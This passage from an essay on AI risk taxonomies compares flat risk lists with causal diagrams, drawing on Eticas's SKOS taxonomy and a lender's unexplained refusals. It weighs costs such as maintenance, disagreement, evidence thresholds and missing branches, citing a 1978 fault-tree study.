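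An item in linked data gets its role from its links, so it can have several roles at once. Someone who thinks unexplained refusals are also a harm can record the lack of explanation as a consequence of the managers' decision and still keep it as a source of further losses. People don't have to choose one classification for every purpose, and they can see which link another person rejects.

Eticas publishes its taxonomy in SKOS, a standard vocabulary for thesauruses and library catalogues. SKOS has standard links to show that one concept is broader than another or closely matches it, but none to show that one causes another. The taxonomy is therefore easy to search and compare with others, but software can't infer from it that opacity makes wrongful refusals harder to correct.

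### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of recording which subdomains worsen which others is the extra work. A flat list of the MIT taxonomy's subdomains has 24 entries, but there are 552 possible links between them (24 × 23). Each direction counts separately because opacity might worsen discrimination without discrimination worsening opacity. Most links could be dismissed quickly, but asking hundreds of experts to rate even a tenth of them would take more than twice as many questions as the Delphi study asked about severity in each scenario.

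Keeping links between frameworks up to date also takes a lot of work. Eticas maintains its matches with other frameworks by hand and calls them tentative. Its table shows no match between its transparency category and China's framework, although TC260 listed explainability first among model risks in version 1.0.

People will also disagree about the links in a diagram, because drawing them requires saying what opacity does. They can put opacity on a list without agreeing on that. For example, one of the lender's analysts might think letters would reverse 100 mistakes and another only 20. At €15 a letter, the first would send them even if silence is only a risk factor, at least until the lender has corrected its data. The second would not, because the letters would cost €45,000 and save €20,000. Having this disagreement in the open is useful, but it can delay a committee that only wanted a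 list.

A committee that resolves such disputes by demanding strong evidence could leave opacity out of its register. The evidence that explanations reduce errors is mixed for staff who use AI advice and thin for applicants who want to appeal. A register that admitted only well-established links, as studies of the burden of disease do, might therefore omit the lender's silence, and the omission would look like proof that the silence is harmless.

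In another context, Eticas sensibly keeps an entry with an empty slot when it knows of a mechanism but has no test for it. A risk register could likewise keep "silence makes mistakes harder to correct" and mark the size of the effect as unknown. The lender could then decide whether to measure it, for example by sending reasons to a random half of its applicants.

The remaining drawback is complexity. A developer with an hour before a release is more likely to use a checklist with the question "Can the people affected find out why?" than to study a diagram with dozens of arrows. But compilers can keep the links in a database and print a short checklist from it. Eticas already works this way with its findings, which auditors write once and turn into different reports for clients, regulators and the public. The people who maintain the database then do most of the extra work.

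This helps outsiders only if the links are public. Eticas has published its established risks but keeps the mechanisms for most of them private as part of what it sells, a commercial interest it discloses. Apart from a few worked examples, the public version is therefore a list of risks much like any other.

### Do people choose better with the links in front of them?

Eticas's validation shows that an auditor can take one risk from a definition to a grade. It doesn't show whether the classification changes which mitigations follow, because it didn't compare auditors who had the mechanisms with auditors who had a flat list or check whether either group recommended better measures.

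An older experiment gives some grounds for caution. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people saw a version with several major branches missing. They should have assigned those failures to the branch for "all other problems", but they added far too little to it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also judged a branch more important when it was split in two.

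A mixed list and a causal diagram could both mislead people in these ways. Missing branches are the greater danger for a diagram, because people have little reason to look for other causes when the set they see looks complete. If the lender's diagram traced wrongful refusals only to biased data and coding errors, its managers might fix both and never ask why nobody had appealed.
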